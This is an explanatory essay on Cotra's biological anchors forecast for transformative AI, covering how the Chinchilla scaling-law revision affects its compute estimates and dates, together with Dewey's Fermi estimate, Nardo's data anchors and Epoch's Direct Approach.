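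The exponent of 0.8 is a compromise between several kinds of evidence. Results in learning theory suggest that the data needed to reach a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which means an exponent of 1. Kaplan and colleagues' work gives two lower exponents, 0.37 from the rule for spending compute and 0.74 from the overfitting relation. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, implies a much higher exponent, 1.39. But that figure describes the smallest dataset that a network cannot simply overfit when it is trained without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. Cotra considered Kaplan's setting more relevant and gave it more weight.

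Her central value ends up close to the overfitting relation. For a model of GPT-3's size, her formula gives 1.7 trillion data points, compared with about a trillion from the overfitting relation. The choice of exponent matters more as the model grows. If all the relations agreed at GPT-3's size, they would diverge as follows by the time a model reached 3 × 10^14 parameters:

| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Growth in data |
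|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 0.37 | × 16 |
| Overfitting relation | 0.74 | × 250 |
| Cotra's central value | 0.8 | × 390 |
| Learning theory | 1 | × 1,700 |
| Hestness and colleagues | 1.39 | × 31,000 |

Cotra used a probability distribution for the exponent, rather than fixing it at 0.8, and another for the constant, K, which also had to cover the possibility that a model would go through its data more than once. The pseudonymous machine-learning writer nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, calls the resulting prior "pretty broad", with substantial weight on linear and steeper growth. Cotra had therefore already allowed for the linear relation that Hoffmann and colleagues later found, though their finding could change the weight given to each possibility.

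Because the exponent relating data to parameters is below 1, the number of data points per parameter falls as models grow. Cotra's central relation gives about 10 data points per parameter at GPT-3's size and about 2 at 3 × 10^14 parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, the ratio stays near 20 at any size.

The relation also has to hold for a different kind of training. It comes mostly from networks that learned by prediction and received feedback on every example, but a transformative model might have to learn by reinforcement, acting for some time before it finds out how well it did. Cotra assumed that each such stretch of activity counts as one data point and that the number of data points follows the same relation. Fitting the relation to the reinforcement-learning runs available at the time instead could shift the result by about a factor of ten.

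### Horizon length

H, the effective horizon length, is how much subjective time a model must go through, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Epoch AI suggests that for a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, H might be the time needed to read the sentence. A model that runs a scientific project might work for years before anyone could judge the result. Each data point lasts H seconds, so learning a task with a horizon a thousand times as long takes a thousand times as much compute.

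Cotra considered horizon lengths (H) from one subjective second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar practised the video game StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, while professional players train for a few. A transformative model would have to pick up unfamiliar skills about as quickly as a person can, and she doubted that researchers could write a training procedure that efficient by hand. Instead, training would have to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning, which is called meta-learning. Evolution seems to have given animals this ability by selecting over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take about as long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

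There are several ways in which the horizon could turn out much shorter:

- People can reward behaviour that usually leads to good results, without waiting for the results themselves.
- A model can learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together.
- Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Someone who has learned the rules of arithmetic from small numbers can apply them to large ones.
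- The long-term part of a task may be simple, so that the model needs few long examples to learn it. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts 20 minutes or more, and still beat strong human players because its short-term tactics were so good.

Most tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed share of the training data goes to skills with a horizon of one second, the same share of the remainder goes to skills with a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

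She therefore split the range into three anchors, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and treated every order of magnitude within an anchor as equally likely. The short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium horizon runs from 1,000 seconds to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours, and the long horizon from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year.

Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis, and that some thought it much too pessimistic. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later attempt to apply the idea, tentatively concludes that it cannot in practice yield a compute requirement for transformative AI, because horizon length is hard to measure and developers can save compute by teaching easier material first. If that is right, the problem is more serious than any error in the data relation.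 Moving from the lowest to the highest exponent in the table above changes the requirement by a factor of about 2,000, while the plausible horizons differ by a factor of a billion.

### One anchor from start to finish

The medium-horizon anchor has the highest weight of the six. With Cotra's central values, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and the model needs ten times as many, so F = 10^16.
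2. Dividing by about 30 gives N = 3 × 10^14 parameters.
3. The data relation gives 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^14 data points.
4. Each data point lasts 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds, for a total of 2.1 × 10^19 subjective seconds. That is about 650 billion years of experience.
5. At 10^16 FLOP per second, training takes 2.1 × 10^35 FLOP.

At the 2020 price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, such a training run would cost about 2 × 10^18 dollars. Karnofsky's summary for lay readers gives a similar figure, "in the ballpark of a million trillion dollars".

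Cotra's stated median for this anchor is lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Part of the difference may arise because she multiplied whole probability distributions, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. The constant of 1,700 may also come from a different version of the draft than the stated results. Those results fit about 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon length, which corresponds to 10^14 data points instead of 6.5 × 10^14. At 10^30 FLOP for each second, the medians for the short and long horizons are about 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37 FLOP. Both are about halfway between powers of ten on a logarithmic scale and can be rounded either way, which explains why Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 and 10^37 where Cotra has 10^31 and 10^38.

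A factor of seven would move the date by only about two years at Cotra's assumed rates of progress. Even the lower figure is about a hundred billion times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

### The other anchors, and how much weight depends on the data relation

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome contains about 750 million bytes, and the anchor assumes that a model could work with only one parameter per byte while still running on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Because training such a model imitates evolution's search for a good genome, the horizon is long (1 to 32 years). Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. She found it more plausible that the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training has to be long-horizon.

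One of her arguments against this anchor depends on how much data a model needs per parameter. She argued that if learning to play new video games required only as many parameters as there are bytes in a mouse's genome, training such a model in 2020 would have cost a few million dollars, and somebody would probably have done it. For this estimate she assumed one data point per parameter. Her usual relation gives 29 per parameter at this size, which raises the cost to about $77 million and makes the lack of such a model less surprising.

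The lifetime and evolution anchors do not depend on parameters or data. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds it takes to reach the age of 32. She then multiplied by about 1,000, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than people do, which gave 10^27 FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she estimated the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed an average of 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a small worm and about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

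Some of these distributions placed a fair amount of probability on amounts of compute that companies could already afford. Cotra considered this implausible, since a company that could have built a transformative model would probably have done so. She excluded everything below 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used for AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of values up to 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median to 10^28. It also removed 10 percent of the short-horizon distribution and hardly affected the others.

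Each anchor's weight is her probability that it describes the cheapest way to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020:

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Uses the data relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | No |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | Yes |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Yes |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Yes |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | Yes |
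| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | No |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | No |

Four of the six anchors, with a combined weight of 75 percent, therefore depend on a relation that the Chinchilla paper revised. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, but the total is the same.) No discovery about scaling laws can directly change the lifetime and evolution anchors, which have a combined weight of 15 percent.

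The 75 percent somewhat overstates how much the forecast depends on the exponent. Cotra notes that the exponent matters less for the genome anchor, because 750 million parameters is close to the size of networks that researchers had already trained, so little extrapolation is needed. For the three neural network anchors, which have 65 percent of the weight, the relation has to hold for models more than a thousand times as large as GPT-3.

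### The forecast date

The combined distribution is extremely wide. Its middle lies near the medium-horizon anchor, since the anchors that require less compute have 35 percent of the weight and the possibilities that require more have another 35 percent. Cotra gave an 80 percent probability that the amount of compute implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. For the 10 percent of cases in which even the evolution anchor was too low, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

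To estimate the date, Cotra started from the largest training run of 2025, which she expected to cost about a billion dollars. At her assumed prices, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms would make that compute worth about four times as much in 2020 terms. With her assumed rates of change for spending, prices and algorithms, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP in the mid-2040s. The full calculation also caps each trend. For example, compute prices stop falling once a dollar buys about a million times as much compute.

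Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, according to Epoch AI. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 defensible.

She also thought the model probably overstated the chances of transformative AI in the near term, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and probably understated them in the long term, because researchers would have had decades to find a cheaper route than one enormous training run.

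Later data suggest that Cotra's projection of affordable compute was too cautious. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at the report, cites an analysis by the critic Crox, which found that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Such an error would make the forecast date too late even if the estimated compute requirement were right.

### Dewey's Fermi estimate

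Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) is a shorter calculation, about ten pages long, that draws heavily on Cotra's work. Dewey also wrote it before the revision, in mid-2021, and in a note added a year later he warns that his analysis of scaling laws does not take models like Chinchilla into account.

Dewey asked whether training runs in the next 20 to 50 years could be large enough to match human abilities. He assumed budgets of $1 billion to $100 billion and prices of 10^19 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, which together give 10^28 to 10^34 FLOP. To estimate the size of the model, he considered any task that a brain can do within a second. A second of brain activity corresponds to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP, which at about 10 FLOP per parameter implies a network with 10^12 to 10^16 parameters.

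He then added a step that Cotra's report lacks. He treated the brain as a network trained until it can no longer improve, and used a scaling law to find the efficiently trained model with the same loss. That model is only about twice as large. In effect, Dewey fixed the size as well, because the target loss follows from the brain's assumed size, even though this looks like a fixed-performance forecast.

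Dewey's scaling law is Kaplan and colleagues' equation for the loss as a function of both model size and data, which also underlies the overfitting relation. He preferred this equation to their direct relation between loss and compute because he thought it more likely to hold for very large models. With Kaplan's constants, minimizing the loss for a fixed amount of compute makes data grow as N^0.74 and model size as C^0.57. The exponent of 0.57 is closer to the Chinchilla rule's 0.50 than to the Kaplan rule's 0.73, even though the equation comes from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper. As a check, Dewey applied the equation to GPT-3's compute budget and got 127 billion parameters, not far from the actual 175 billion.

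To cover tasks other than language modelling, Dewey let the data exponent vary between 0.5 and 1 and used a wide range of constants. The constants play much the same role as Cotra's horizon length, because tasks with rare or poor feedback need far more data. The resulting data requirement ranges from 10^12 to 10^26 data points. Linear growth in data was already within Cotra's prior and at the upper edge of Dewey's range, so the Chinchilla exponent alone would not have fallen outside his range. He gave no probabilities for particular years. He concluded only that foreseeable training runs had a reasonable chance of being large enough for all but the hardest-to-learn tasks, most clearly if a government spent as much as the United States did on the Manhattan or Apollo projects.

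## Cotra's 2022 update and the dispute over which way the revision points

Cotra updated her forecast in August 2022, four months after the Chinchilla paper came out. She expected transformative AI about ten years sooner than before, yet she listed the Chinchilla result among the reasons for expecting it later. This puzzled several readers, because DeepMind had shown how to train a better model with the same compute.

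### The new probabilities

| Probability of transformative AI | Year, as of 2020 | Year, as of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Cotra's 2022 update raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. One reader found it odd that the new forecast added almost 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s but only 1 a year in the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending on large training runs was growing fast from a low level and could not do so for decades. If this rapid growth ended without producing transformative AI, each later year would bring a smaller increase in compute and so a smaller chance of developing it.

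Cotra's most important reason for the earlier dates was that she thought a transformative model could be less capable than she had assumed. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost anything a person can do by remote work, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up the development of all the others. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating every field, and she thought AI research was also easier to learn from short tasks.

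Cotra had also stopped believing that the first transformative models must learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main argument for long horizons. She therefore gave explicit weight to a possibility she called GPT-N, in which developers scale up a language model to roughly the size of a brain and do little else. GPT-N has a horizon length of about one subjective second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for the short-horizon anchor, so it requires about one-thirtieth as much compute.

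Her other reasons were smaller. Revenue from AI products could attract more research and investment than her trend lines assumed, and AI could automate part of the research. Deep learning progress had not stalled, and on some benchmarks it had been faster than forecast. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5).

Cotra thought the considerations on the other side were a lot weaker. They included Chinchilla and the fact that companies had been slower than she expected to build useful products on language models.

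### Why the revision pointed to a later date

Her argument follows from the way she had built the 2020 forecast:

1. A transformative model needs about as much computation to run as a human brain, within a modest factor.
2. That running cost implies a number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14.
3. A model of this size will be transformative if it gets enough suitable training, and scaling laws indicate how much is enough.
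4. The 2020 report took the data requirement to grow as N^0.8, largely because of Kaplan and colleagues' results. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, data should grow in proportion to N.
5. The same model therefore needs more data, and more compute to process it.

In Cotra's words, the update is that "we need more data than I might have thought".

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the evidence for linear growth in data is good. The estimates of brain computation and parameter count come from neuroscience and the design of existing networks, and the Chinchilla experiments don't directly affect them. The weak point is the assumption that a model of a given size will reach a given ability with "enough" training.

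"Enough data" also means something different under the two laws. Cotra's relation was close to Kaplan and colleagues' overfitting relation, which describes a model trained until it has nearly stopped improving. A developer who has reached the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would do better to spend part of any additional compute on a larger model, but the existing model could still improve a good deal with more data. Putting the Chinchilla ratio into Cotra's formula therefore assumes that a brain-sized model becomes transformative at about the point where its training is compute-optimal, which neither paper establishes.

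### The size of the effect

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Hilton made the first estimate in March 2022, in the discussion under nostalgebraist's post about the new paper. If a transformative model has to be 100,000 times as large as existing ones, it needs 10,000 times as much data with an exponent of 0.8 and 100,000 times as much with an exponent of 1. The change in exponent therefore raises the compute requirement tenfold. Hilton expected this to delay the forecast by a few years for someone who relied entirely on the neural network anchors.

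Hilton's estimate compares only the exponents, but the result also depends on where the extrapolation starts. A model with 10^14 parameters is 571 times as large as GPT-3, and for that increase in size, the change of exponent raises the data requirement by a factor of only 3.6. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, while under the Chinchilla rule, the figure is 20 at any model size. Scaling up from GPT-3's actual training data with an exponent of 0.8 gives a requirement of 4.8 × 10^13 tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives 2 × 10^15, about 40 times as many.

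Cotra's central relation set the data requirement at 1,700 × N^0.8 data points for a model with N parameters, and was not based on GPT-3's actual training data. At GPT-3's size it gives almost 10 data points per parameter, so the Chinchilla rule only doubles her figure there. For the 3 × 10^14 parameters of her central estimate, the requirement rises from 6.5 × 10^14 data points to 6 × 10^15, a factor of 9.2. This combines the factor of 2.1 already present at GPT-3's size with a factor of 4.4 that arises because the Chinchilla requirement grows faster with model size.

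The growth rates Cotra used for the medium-horizon anchor convert these factors into years. Together, they give 1.4 doublings of effective compute a year.

| Calculation | Increase in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton: model 100,000 times larger, exponent only | × 10 | 2.4 years |
| GPT-3 to 10^14 parameters, exponent only | × 3.6 | 1.3 years |
| The same, starting from GPT-3's actual data | × 40 | 3.8 years |
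| Cotra's relation at 10^14 parameters | × 7.4 | 2.1 years |
| Cotra's relation at 3 × 10^14 parameters | × 9.2 | 2.3 years |

The factor of 9.2 depends on the ratio staying at 20 tokens per parameter for a model 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. The 2024 refit gives a ratio of 12 at that size, and so a 5.6-fold increase. The constants in the 2022 paper give about 320 tokens per parameter, which would have raised Cotra's requirement 150-fold. However, the medians she stated for her anchors correspond to only about 10^14 data points. From that lower starting point, a ratio of 20 means a 60-fold increase and a delay of about four years.

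The delays would also be longer if they fell late in the forecast. Cotra's effective compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor in the 2040s, when spending is close to its ceiling of 1 percent of GDP. Without growth in spending, making up a factor of 9.2 takes 3.6 years. She also capped algorithmic gains for this anchor at a factor of 1,000, which doublings every two years would reach by about 2040. If only falling prices remain to close the gap, the delay is eight years. At the recent pace of about 11-fold a year, however, the delay is less than one year.

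The revision does not affect all of her anchors in the same way. The three neural network anchors differ only in their horizon lengths, so the same factor applies to each. For models with fewer than about 4.4 billion parameters, though, the Chinchilla rule requires less data than Cotra's relation did, and the genome anchor assumes only 750 million:

| Anchor | Stated median (FLOP) | With 20 data points per parameter |
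|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 9 × 10^31 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^35 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 9 × 10^38 |

These figures overstate the effect on Cotra's full forecast because it already gave some weight to linear growth. Nostalgebraist therefore came to think the news was less relevant to her report than it first seemed.

An increase of about ninefold is also small beside the other changes in the 2022 update. Cotra's correction to the 2020 price of compute cancels it almost exactly, and moving weight from the short-horizon anchor to GPT-N has three times its effect in the opposite direction. These changes help explain why her dates moved earlier even though she counted Chinchilla as a reason for delay.

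### Can a cheaper recipe raise the cost?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Hilton that the revision should shorten timelines overall, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute than earlier projections had implied. A reader of Cotra's update argued similarly that developers could still follow the old rule and get the same results with the same compute, so finding a better rule couldn't increase the compute needed.

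This is true of what developers can do, but it doesn't settle what a forecaster should expect. Cotra assumed, without knowing, that training a brain-sized model with 3 × 10^14 parameters on 6.5 × 10^14 data points would be enough. Developers can still do that training run with the compute she calculated, but Chinchilla suggests that the result would be worse than she had reason to expect in 2020, because about two data points per parameter is too few. If so, her estimate should rise because the old one was too optimistic, not because reaching a given level of performance now takes more compute.

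How much worse the result would be is another matter. By the refitted loss formula, the 2020 run would end with a reducible loss of 0.012, and the run with 20 tokens per parameter would reach 0.008. A compute-optimal run could match the 0.012 with a model about a third the size and a quarter less compute. So for one and the same training run, the revision multiplies the requirement by nine if the size is fixed and lowers it by a quarter if the loss is fixed. (All of this extrapolates a formula for text prediction far beyond the models used to fit it.)

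Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, points out that the Chinchilla formula predicts a higher loss than Kaplan and colleagues' equation for most combinations of model size and data, including very large ones. For the model size and data of Cotra's run, Kaplan's equation gives a total loss of 0.90 and the refitted Chinchilla formula gives 1.83. This complicates forecasts that fix performance, because a target loss chosen from the 2020 equation might now be out of reach. Nardo does not think this justifies longer timelines, because Kaplan's equation has no irreducible loss and must fail eventually anyway. But the difference means that fixing performance lowers the compute estimate only if the forecaster uses the same loss formula for both the old and the new way of training.

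In reply to Kokotajlo, nostalgebraist distinguished between when transformative AI will arrive and when Cotra's model predicts it will. nostalgebraist argued that the revision ought to bring the actual date closer, unless a shortage of data interferes, but that it pushes Cotra's date back because she bases her parameter count on the compute needed to run a brain. In nostalgebraist's phrase, her method is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'". Even if researchers find a way to get more out of each parameter, her calculation still requires the same number of parameters.

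Hilton granted that a more efficient recipe could shorten timelines but thought the effect was much smaller than Kokotajlo supposed. Forecasters already assume that algorithms improve every year, so a discovery should bring the forecast date closer only if it exceeds the progress they expected. In Hilton's view, the Chinchilla result did not come close to several years of unexpected progress. This is a fair point about any single advance, but it applies less to the increase in Cotra's data requirement, since her model did not include a trend of the data relation getting worse.

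As a remedy within Cotra's framework, Kokotajlo also proposed lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. Rohin Shah, in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, was less sure that this is justified, because Cotra had based that estimate on reasoning about brains, and he did not think the new paper clearly affected that reasoning. He thought that someone who extrapolates recent progress should simply shorten their timelines, since the same budget now buys better capabilities. In the biological anchors framework, however, changing only the input that describes how data grow with model size makes the date later. If the paper doesn't affect the reasoning about brains, Shah wrote, perhaps "you really should update towards longer timelines overall".

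### Anchoring on data

In September 2022, Nardo proposed keeping the comparison with biology but applying it to training data instead of parameter count. In Nardo's simplified version of Cotra's method, the forecaster extends the trend in parameter counts until it reaches the number of synapses in a human brain. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers use less of each increase in compute to make models larger, so the trend takes longer to get there. If the forecaster instead extends the trend in training data until it matches the amount a person or a human lineage has taken in, the same rule brings the date closer, because training data now grows faster.

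Nardo gives no dates, but they can be calculated from the trends Nardo fitted to 45 language models from 2018 to 2022. Parameters grew threefold a year, tokens grew 2.3-fold, and their product grew 6.8-fold. For the data target, Nardo suggests up to 100,000 words a day, at two tokens per word, over two million years of evolution, for a total of 1.46 × 10^14 tokens. For the size target, the table uses Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters.

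| Target | Trend before the revision | With the 2022 formula's exponents | With 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^14 parameters | 2030 | 2033 | 2032 |
| 1.46 × 10^14 tokens | 2030 | 2027 | 2028 |

The two targets happen to coincide on the old trend, and the revision then moves them in opposite directions by roughly two to three years each. (The data dates ignore any limit on the supply of text.)

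The calculation shows that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of anchor, but it gives little reason to prefer data. For a single person, Nardo multiplies the same daily intake by 50 years to get 3.7 billion tokens (the essay mistakenly gives 5.48 million). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 80 times as many tokens in 2020, so AI had passed this target without becoming transformative two years before Nardo proposed it. The evolutionary figure assumes that human ancestors heard as much language two million years ago as talkative people do now. Nardo calls both figures upper bounds and ranks this point seventh in confidence among the essay's eight implications.

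In the point ranked last, Nardo expects more room for algorithmic improvement under the Chinchilla rule. If Hoffmann and colleagues are right, language models lacked data, and people show that it is possible to learn from far less. If Kaplan and colleagues were right, the main limit was model size, and there is no biological example of a system that does better with fewer parameters, since the brain has more than any of these models. In the comments, Nardo compares language models to a marathon runner who has reached the halfway mark in a good time with her shoelaces untied; anyone who learns about the laces should expect her to finish faster.

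Commenters on the essay didn't accept the analogy. One replied that everyone knows how to tie a shoelace, while a research programme can go for years without the insight it needs. Felix Hofstätter pointed out that progress through new ideas is harder to predict than progress through more compute, so relying on it could just as well lengthen timelines. Moreover, the gap in data efficiency between people and networks was already known before 2022. Cotra had discussed it at length in 2020 and treated it as a reason for long horizons, and therefore for a higher compute requirement.

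### Are brains short of data?

The best case for reducing the required model size rests on how brains evolved. For a developer, doubling the data adds as much training compute as doubling the parameters. The tradeoff is different for animals. Shah later observed, in an exchange with a reader, that doubling the length of childhood gives an animal many more chances to die before it reproduces, while doubling the size of its brain mainly requires more energy. If a longer childhood reduced an animal's fitness more than a larger brain did, evolution would have favoured large brains that learn from little experience. A smaller network with plenty of data might then match them, and Cotra's parameter count would be too high.

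With Nardo's figures of 3.7 billion tokens and 3 × 10^14 parameters, a brain-sized network would have about one token for every 80,000 parameters, while the Chinchilla rule calls for 20 tokens per parameter. People also learn from their senses. One reader of Cotra's update put the total at 10^15 bits (a billion seconds at a million bits per second), or about 3 bits per parameter. A token from GPT-3's vocabulary carries at most 16 bits, so 20 tokens carry at most about 300, and the brain still falls short by a factor of roughly 100. The real shortfall is probably larger, because much of what people see is repetitive.

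Experience has to supply most of the detail in a human brain, because the genome has only about 750 million bytes, far too few to set hundreds of trillions of synapses individually. Evolution can pass on a general plan and some instincts. This weakens the objection that evolution counts as part of the brain's training, which would mean that the data behind the brain are enormous and its size was the scarce resource, reversing the argument.

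The more serious objection, which Shah also raised, is that brains may learn by better methods than artificial networks do. In that case a brain could be well trained on an amount of data that would leave a network of the same size nearly useless. The Chinchilla formula gives this objection some support. Taken literally, the refit gives a reducible loss of 0.67 for a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss with 1.1 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens, and GPT-3's reducible loss is 0.19. If brains learned from text as these networks do, GPT-3 would have been far ahead of people in 2020, yet it plainly could not do a scientist's job. Either people extract much more from each word, or they learn mostly from other experience, or the loss on text is a poor measure of what they can do. In any of these cases, the formula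 cannot predict how much smaller than a brain a transformative network could be.

Jacob Cannell, commenting on Nardo's essay, argued that the main lesson of Chinchilla is to be less confident that any scaling law for current language models applies to general intelligence. He reasoned that people do better on the relevant tasks with orders of magnitude less data.

A large network may also be preferable to a small one that reaches the same loss, because Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. A small model trained for very long might match what a person can already do but still be slower to learn something new. In 2020 Cotra considered quick learning nearly essential for a transformative model, which made a brain-sized network a natural requirement. She no longer did in her 2022 update, which weakened the case for holding the size fixed.

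### The premise that decides the direction

The revision's effect depends on whether a transformative model must use about as much compute to run as a brain does, however long it trains. If it must, Cotra's inference is correct and the revision raises the compute requirement. If more training can substitute for size, developers can choose a smaller network, and the new rule helps them find the combination of size and training that needs the least compute.

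Gopher and Chinchilla are a small-scale example of both. A forecaster who had assumed a model of Gopher's size would have had to raise the estimate to 17 times Gopher's compute. If the target had instead been Gopher's exam results, a model a quarter the size would have been more than enough. The experiment that increased the data requirement for each parameter count also showed that parameter count is a poor guide to performance. This is a stronger reason to doubt Cotra's fixed size than Shah's summary suggests, though the paper contains no evidence about brains.

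However, data can substitute for model size only up to a point. In the Chinchilla formula, more data does not reduce the loss due to limited size, so every level of performance requires a minimum size. With the refit constants, that minimum is about one-seventh of the compute-optimal size. Fixing the size would therefore be a reasonable approximation if there were reason to think that the human brain is near the minimum size for what it does. The comparison between childhood and brain size suggests that the brain may be well above that minimum, but even that is uncertain because the brain may have better learning rules.

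Training compute now grows with the square of model size, because the compute per data point and the amount of data both grow in proportion to size. A model one-third as large as Cotra's central estimate would therefore cancel the ninefold increase, and a smaller one would reverse the effect. That reduction is small relative to Cotra's own range for the parameter count, which ran from 10^13 to 10^17.

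## A forecast built on the revised law: Epoch's Direct Approach (2023)

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) fixed the performance a model must reach, rather than its size as Cotra had, and calculated the compute required from the Chinchilla loss formula. Barnett named this the Direct Approach because it extrapolates the performance of language models rather than a proxy such as the size of the brain.

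The formula predicts loss, but it isn't obvious what loss a transformative model would have. In 2021, Barnett had tried to get around this by extending the trend in language models' scores to an estimate of the human level. He explains in a blog post on the new method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), that he had in effect equated the human level with the irreducible loss, E. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model gets ever closer to E without reaching it, so that target would take infinite compute. The forecaster therefore has to decide how close to E a model must get. Barnett and Besiroglu decide this using a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a model is good enough at a task once an expert judge cannot tell its work from a person's over the length of the task.

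### Loss as evidence for a judge

In information theory, a model's loss on human-written text has two parts. One is the entropy of the text, which is its inherent unpredictability. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writers. If E equals the entropy, the reducible loss is the divergence:

L − E = average of ln(p/q)

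Here p is the probability that a human writer would produce the next token in a given context, q is the probability the model assigns to that token, and the average is over human text.

A judge can use the same ratio to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. Suppose the judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time. If people would write the next token 3 percent of the time and the model 2 percent of the time, the odds of a human author rise by a factor of 1.5. An ideal judge knows both probabilities exactly, updates the odds after every token, and stops after reaching a chosen level of confidence. The statistician Abraham Wald published this procedure, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945.

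On a logarithmic scale the factors add up, which makes it easy to calculate how long the judge will take:

1. For 90 percent confidence the odds must reach 9 to 1 in one direction or the other, and ln 9 is 2.197.
2. The judge ends up at the right answer 90 percent of the time and at the wrong one 10 percent of the time. The average evidence for the truth at the end is therefore 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758.
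3. Each token contributes L − E on average.
4. The judge therefore needs about 1.758 / (L − E) tokens on average.

With the constants in the 2022 paper, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.227, so an ideal judge could tell its writing from a human's after about 8 tokens. Halving the reducible loss doubles the number of tokens the judge needs.

The derivation assumes that the judge stops exactly at the threshold, although a single revealing token can carry the odds far past it. It also treats language as stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its statistics never change and that one sufficiently long text is representative of all texts. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language is neither, since a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back. Finally, the loss comes from the model's predictions of human text, whereas the judge may be reading text that the model wrote.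 In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) points out that the divergence measured on the model's text is a different quantity, but treats the two as equal on the grounds that the model is already close to human.

### K-performance and the slowdown factor

A model's k-performance is the average number of tokens a judge needs to tell its output from a human's. The definition also applies to other tasks, such as chess, where a sample is a move. In Barnett and Besiroglu's example, a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner than that, so the program would be very hard to identify in any one game and should play about as well as a grandmaster.

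People are worse judges than the ideal one, and the method accounts for this with a single number, the slowdown factor s. A judge with a slowdown factor of 10 takes ten times as many tokens to become equally sure:

k = s × 1.758 / (L − E)

The same formula holds, on average, if the judge weighs evidence correctly but notices only a tenth of it. With a slowdown of 53, a judge needs about 410 tokens instead of 8 when judging Chinchilla's output.

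Epoch AI calls this perhaps the most subjective of its inputs, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained people recognise a model's text. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to collect some. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90 percent sure of its source. They would be rewarded for speed and for being right about nine times in ten. The researchers would then compare the volunteers' reading times with the ideal judge's. Liu finds this hard to carry out as described, because the ideal judge's time depends on the exact probability of each human phrase, and most phrases never occur in any collection of text. Liu suggests asking people to tell two language models apart instead, since the probabilities both models assign to phrases are known.

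Barnett also offers a rougher way to choose the slowdown factor. He suggests that someone who thinks Chinchilla can stay coherent for the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should pick a factor between 10 and 50. This kind of reasoning led him to a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP for transformative AI with 2022 algorithms, and a firm upper bound of 10^40 FLOP.

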